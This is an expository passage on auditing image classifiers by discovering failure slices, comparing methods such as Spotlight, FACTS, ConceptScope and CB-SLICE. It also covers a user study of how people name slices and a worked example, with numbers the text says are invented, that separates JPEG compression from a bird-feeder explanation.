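An audit can also group the errors first and describe the groups in words afterwards. Domino, described earlier, does this, but it groups images by their vectors from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Other methods group inputs by the audited model's internal vectors, so they need words only to describe what the inputs in a group have in common.

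### Searching for regions of high error

The method that d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced starts from the last hidden layer of the audited model, where similar inputs tend to have similar vectors. It looks for a region in which the model's loss is high. Let $x_i$ be the vector of input $i$ and $\ell_i$ the loss on it. A spotlight with centre $\mu$ and precision $\tau$ gives each input the weight

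$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\big),$$

so an input at the centre counts fully and a distant one doesn't count at all. The method chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i\geq S.$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the best spotlight would contain only the input with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set $S$ to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. They find another spotlight by lowering each input's loss in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight and searching again.

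On a classifier that guesses gender from faces, one spotlight contained faces in profile, another contained young children, and a third contained faces in shadow. The faces with the highest individual losses shared no theme. On a model that rates product reviews, one spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated as negative because it had learned only from English.

The search can fail if the audited model relies completely on a spurious feature. Suppose a bird classifier's last layer represents only the background, and the validation set has 950 landbirds and 50 waterbirds, all on land. All 1,000 vectors lie close together, and the classifier labels every bird a landbird. It gets all 50 waterbirds wrong, but no spotlight can separate them from the landbirds, and the error rate in that region is only 5%.

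d'Eon and colleagues expected this kind of difficulty on Waterbirds. It may explain a result in *CB-SLICE*, which tested Spotlight on Waterbirds with validation images that had the same strong correlation as the training images. For each known failure slice, the test took the group that matched it best and checked that group's ten most typical images. On average, at most 5% of them belonged to the slice.

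### Strengthening the bias first

*FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, avoids this problem by examining one class at a time. Within the waterbird class, the birds on land stand out because the classifier gives them different scores from the birds on water. But an ordinary classifier may have memorised these exceptions during training, so FACTS first trains a more biased one.

This version has a very strong penalty on large weights, which limits how complicated a rule the network can learn. It tends to learn the easy feature, such as the background, and to get the exceptions confidently wrong. To choose the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty without knowing what the bias is, Yenamandra and colleagues use the probability $p_\lambda(y\mid x)$ that the network gives to the correct class $y$. They measure how much it varies within each class and average over the $C$ classes:

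$$\sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\operatorname{Var}_{x\in y}\big[p_\lambda(y\mid x)\big].$$

The variance is largest when the network is confidently right on some images in a class and confidently wrong on the rest. On one dataset, the biased version was 23 points more accurate on training images that fitted the correlation than on those that broke it. For an ordinary network, the difference was 0.1 points.

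FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class separately, maximising

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(b_i\mid S_j)^{\alpha},$$

where $z_i$ is the image's CLIP vector, $b_i$ contains the biased model's scores for all classes, and $\alpha$ sets how much those scores count. Domino uses only the predicted label, which says less about how the model reached it.

On Waterbirds, FACTS and Domino both found the failure slices perfectly. A harder test used six kinds of object and six settings, with 95% of the training images in each setting showing the same kind of object. This left 30 rare combinations to find. In FACTS's best-matching groups, 62% of the ten most typical images showed the right combination, compared with 27% in Domino's. But FACTS makes 36 groups per class, or 216 in all, and an engineer would not know which ones match best. Sorting them by accuracy helps, because groups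 of rare combinations mostly come first.

The groups also partly reflect the failures of the biased version. The audited model may have learned to handle some of these cases, so the engineer still has to measure the audited model's error rate on each group.

### Tracing errors to internal features

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, describe a method that leaves the audited model unchanged. For one class at a time, it takes the images that the model assigned to that class, cuts them into patches, and records the activations of a late layer, which are never negative. It then approximates the matrix of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

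$$A\approx UW^{\top},\qquad U\geq 0,\; W\geq 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction in the activation space, called a concept, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each patch. Because the amounts can't be negative, concepts can only add to one another. This tends to produce recognisable parts, such as bird features or sea. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class for photographs.

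The next step finds which concepts would have to change to correct an error. For a misclassified image with activations $a$ and loss $L$, the method calculates

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. This moves the activations, not the model's weights, towards the correct answer. A waterbird that the model took for a landbird already has bird features, so the step mostly adds sea. For a landbird that the model took for a waterbird, the step mostly removes sea.

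A concept's score is the average of these two effects. Suppose the concept "sea" is active in 10% of the missed waterbirds before the step and 90% after it, and in 85% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds before the step and 25% after it. Its score is then $(0.80+0.60)/2=0.70$. Vitry and colleagues treated concepts with scores above 0.55 as spurious.

An engineer can remove such a concept without naming it, by subtracting it from the activations whenever the model runs. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. For a blond-hair classifier, it raised accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% for the hair classifier.

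The hair classifier had a known gender bias, but none of the concepts correlated strongly with gender. An automatic labeller described one concept as "human hair", "hair" and "body hair", while its patches suggested hair length and shape. Removing the concepts helped, even though these labels would tell an engineer very little about a classifier of hair colour. The method needs enough errors, and its small patches make it poor at isolating features spread across a whole image.

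### Where words enter

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) search the dataset for spurious features without using the audited model's errors. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each CLIP vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They then look for entries that are unusually strong in one class but not needed to recognise it. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach.

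This can reveal a risk even if the validation set contains no turtles in other places. But a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a particular classifier relies on it. In the test with six objects and six settings, ConceptScope scored 74%, compared with 61% for FACTS.

CB-SLICE works only on models that first predict a fixed list of named features, such as "medium size", and then calculate the class from those predictions. It groups errors by the feature predictions behind them. In Waterbirds, it traced one group of errors on landbirds to false predictions of "medium size", a feature that nearly always indicates a waterbird in this dataset. CB-SLICE scored higher than Domino on Waterbirds. But its feature list already included the background, so the result doesn't show what it would find if the cause of the errors were missing from the list.

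| Method | What it groups or ranks | Where words enter |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Inputs, by the audited model's last layer | After grouping, when a person looks at the inputs or lists their most distinctive words |
| FACTS | Images of one class, by a biased model's scores and CLIP vectors | After grouping, through keywords from captions |
| Gradient probes (Vitry and colleagues) | Directions in the audited model's activations | After ranking, through an image classifier that labels the patches |
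| ConceptScope | Dictionary entries learned from CLIP vectors | During sorting, through class names; GPT-4o's descriptions are only for readers |
| CB-SLICE | Errors, by predicted features | Before training, through the list of features |

A bad caption in FACTS can give a group the wrong name, but an engineer can still look at the group. In CB-SLICE, no explanation can include a feature that is missing from the list.

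### What the representation can separate

Whether an audit groups compressed images together depends on which encoder produces its image vectors. Ramos and colleagues measured what share of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). The share was 70.0% for a version of CLIP and 54.1% for DINOv2, and would be about 50% for an encoder that ignored the camera. An audit based on CLIP is therefore more likely than one based on DINOv2 to group photographs by how a device made or saved them.

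The advantage of using the audited model's own last layer is that the model calculates its answer from that layer, so anything that changes the answer must also change the vector. But the layer can merge different causes, since fog, blur and compression might all move an image to the same place. An outside encoder such as CLIP may keep them apart, but it may also miss the real cause or group images by features that don't affect the audited model. For example, if a network has learned to ignore compression, as in the experiments by Stojnić and colleagues with randomly compressed training images, CLIP may still group its inputs by compression.

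Yenamandra and colleagues compared CLIP vectors with the classifier's own scores. In the test with six objects and six settings, CLIP vectors alone reached 38%, the classifier's scores alone 58%, and both together 62%. The classifier's scores were more useful in this test, but they came from the version that the researchers had deliberately made more biased, and an ordinary classifier's scores might be less useful.

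Even a clear group can get a useless description. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) audited a CLIP-type classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos, using the same model's vectors to form the groups. The classifier was right on 44% of the images in one group and on 79% to 100% in the others. Almost all the images in the weak group came from one low-quality video. GPT-5 mini described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which would fit almost any set of photographs. Alblas and colleagues note that the existing records of each image's source video would have revealed the same group.

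They also added rain, snow, motion blur or one of two kinds of blackout to photographs of dogs. The five kinds of damage ended up in only three groups, with rain and snow together and blur mixed with one kind of blackout. The description of the blur group included "indoor", which was not consistently true of its images.

### People misname slices too

Replacing the captioner with a person doesn't solve the naming problem. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 60 groups of images to 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The audited model detected everyday objects, such as giraffes and broccoli. Domino and a similar method called PlaneSpot produced 40 of the groups, and the other 20 were random samples of errors. Three students saw each group and wrote down where they thought the model failed, which gave 180 hypotheses.

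To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find matching images and checked the matches by hand. They found enough images for 136 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general. Of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

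Participants also marked which of the 20 images shown for each slice fitted their description. Whether a description was correct had almost no correlation (0.06) with how many images it fitted, so a slice's coherence was not a
 useful sign of a real failure. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. With fewer than 100 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but not a strong one.

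The way these methods select images can explain this. Suppose a model misses 10% of all giraffes and 10% of the 200 giraffes standing near fences. A method that looks for similar images with many errors could return exactly the 20 missed giraffes near fences. Every image would fit the description "giraffes near fences", and the model would have failed on all of them, even though its error rate is no higher near fences.

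People also described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. Experts might agree more often in their own field, but an engineer should still treat a person's description as a hypothesis to test, just like one from a language model.

### Using a slice without a name

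The first step is to check the slice on new images, which doesn't require naming it. With Spotlight, a new image belongs to the slice if its weight $k$ is above zero, so the engineer can label a sample of these images and count the errors.

The engineer can search unlabelled photographs for those whose vectors lie closest to the slice, then add them to the training set. The people who label them need to identify only each photograph's class, not what the photographs in the slice have in common.

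**Reweighting the training data.** Another option is to give the slice more weight in training. When d'Eon and colleagues repeatedly searched for a spotlight and reweighted the data during training, spotlights covering 10% of the data made little difference, and with spotlights covering 1%, the model hardly learned anything. Reweighting one fixed slice might work better, but they did not report testing that.

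**Monitoring.** Suppose the classifier errs on 40% of a slice and 8% of everything else. If the slice makes up 2% of the images, the overall error rate is 8.6%. If its share rises to 10%, the overall error rate becomes 11.2%. The engineer can notice this increase in share before anyone labels the new images, and send images from the slice to a person for checking.

**Asking an expert.** Among groups of chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognised one by the letter "R" at the side and another by its very high contrast. They couldn't tell what the other groups had in common, partly because they were not radiologists. An expert can also say which further errors belong to a group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on errors in detecting toxic comments. The best methods reached competitive accuracy on several slices with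 only 2% to 10% of the membership labels. But people had defined those slices in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well an expert would recognise an unfamiliar pattern.

Some decisions require a name for the failure slice. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a car company that could collect more photographs in snowy regions, or delay a release there, once it knew that its detector missed stop signs in snow. Without a name for the slice, the company can't predict whether the detector will fail in a region until it has images from there. An unnamed slice is also defined by one set of vectors, so if retraining changes them, the engineer has to use saved example images to find the slice again.

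### From a cluster to a tested hypothesis

In this example with invented numbers, an engineer audits a bird classifier on 10,000 photographs. Clustering the photographs by their CLIP vectors produces a group of 400 with an error rate of about 26%, compared with 9.8% overall. The captions of 240 of these photographs mention a bird feeder, so the audit reports that the classifier fails on birds at feeders.

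The engineer then compares the group with the other photographs on everything in the file records, such as camera, image size and compression. JPEG files don't store a quality score, but software can estimate one from the tables that control how much detail the file discards. The estimated quality is below 30 for 320 of the 400 photographs in the group, but for only 480 of the other 9,600. Cramér's V, the measure of association that Stojnić and colleagues used, is 0.54 between the group and low quality and 0.34 between the group and feeders. Compression therefore describes the group better, and the error counts show which feature matters to the classifier:

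| | Quality below 30 | Quality 30 or above | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder | 120 errors in 400 (30%) | 48 errors in 600 (8%) | 168 errors in 1,000 (16.8%) |
| No feeder | 120 errors in 400 (30%) | 688 errors in 8,600 (8%) | 808 errors in 9,000 (9.0%) |

Photographs with feeders have more errors only because more of them are heavily compressed, perhaps because many came from the same website. But compressed photographs might also be older or come from worse cameras. To separate the effect of compression from these other factors, the engineer takes 1,000 new high-quality photographs and saves each one twice, at quality 90 and at quality 20. Both copies come from the same shot, so the bird and the camera are the same.

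The classifier gets 80 of the lightly compressed copies wrong and 260 of the heavily compressed ones. Heavy compression turns 200 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. These two numbers would be about equal if compression made no difference, but they differ by 12 standard errors. The error rate rises by 18 points, which accounts for most of the 22-point gap in the original photographs. The rest could come from older cameras or from photographs compressed several times. The records don't always show earlier compression, because saving a damaged photograph again at high quality raises the estimated quality without restoring the detail.

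The classifier's wrong answers can show why compression matters. If compression only destroys detail, the classifier should mostly confuse species that look alike, and the engineer can add compressed photographs to the training set or ask users for better ones. The classifier may also have learned to use compression as a clue, if the training photographs of some species came from a heavily compressed source. It would then tend to give those species' names to compressed photographs of other birds, and Cramér's V would show an association between compression and species in the training set. Saving every training photograph at a random compression setting would break that association.
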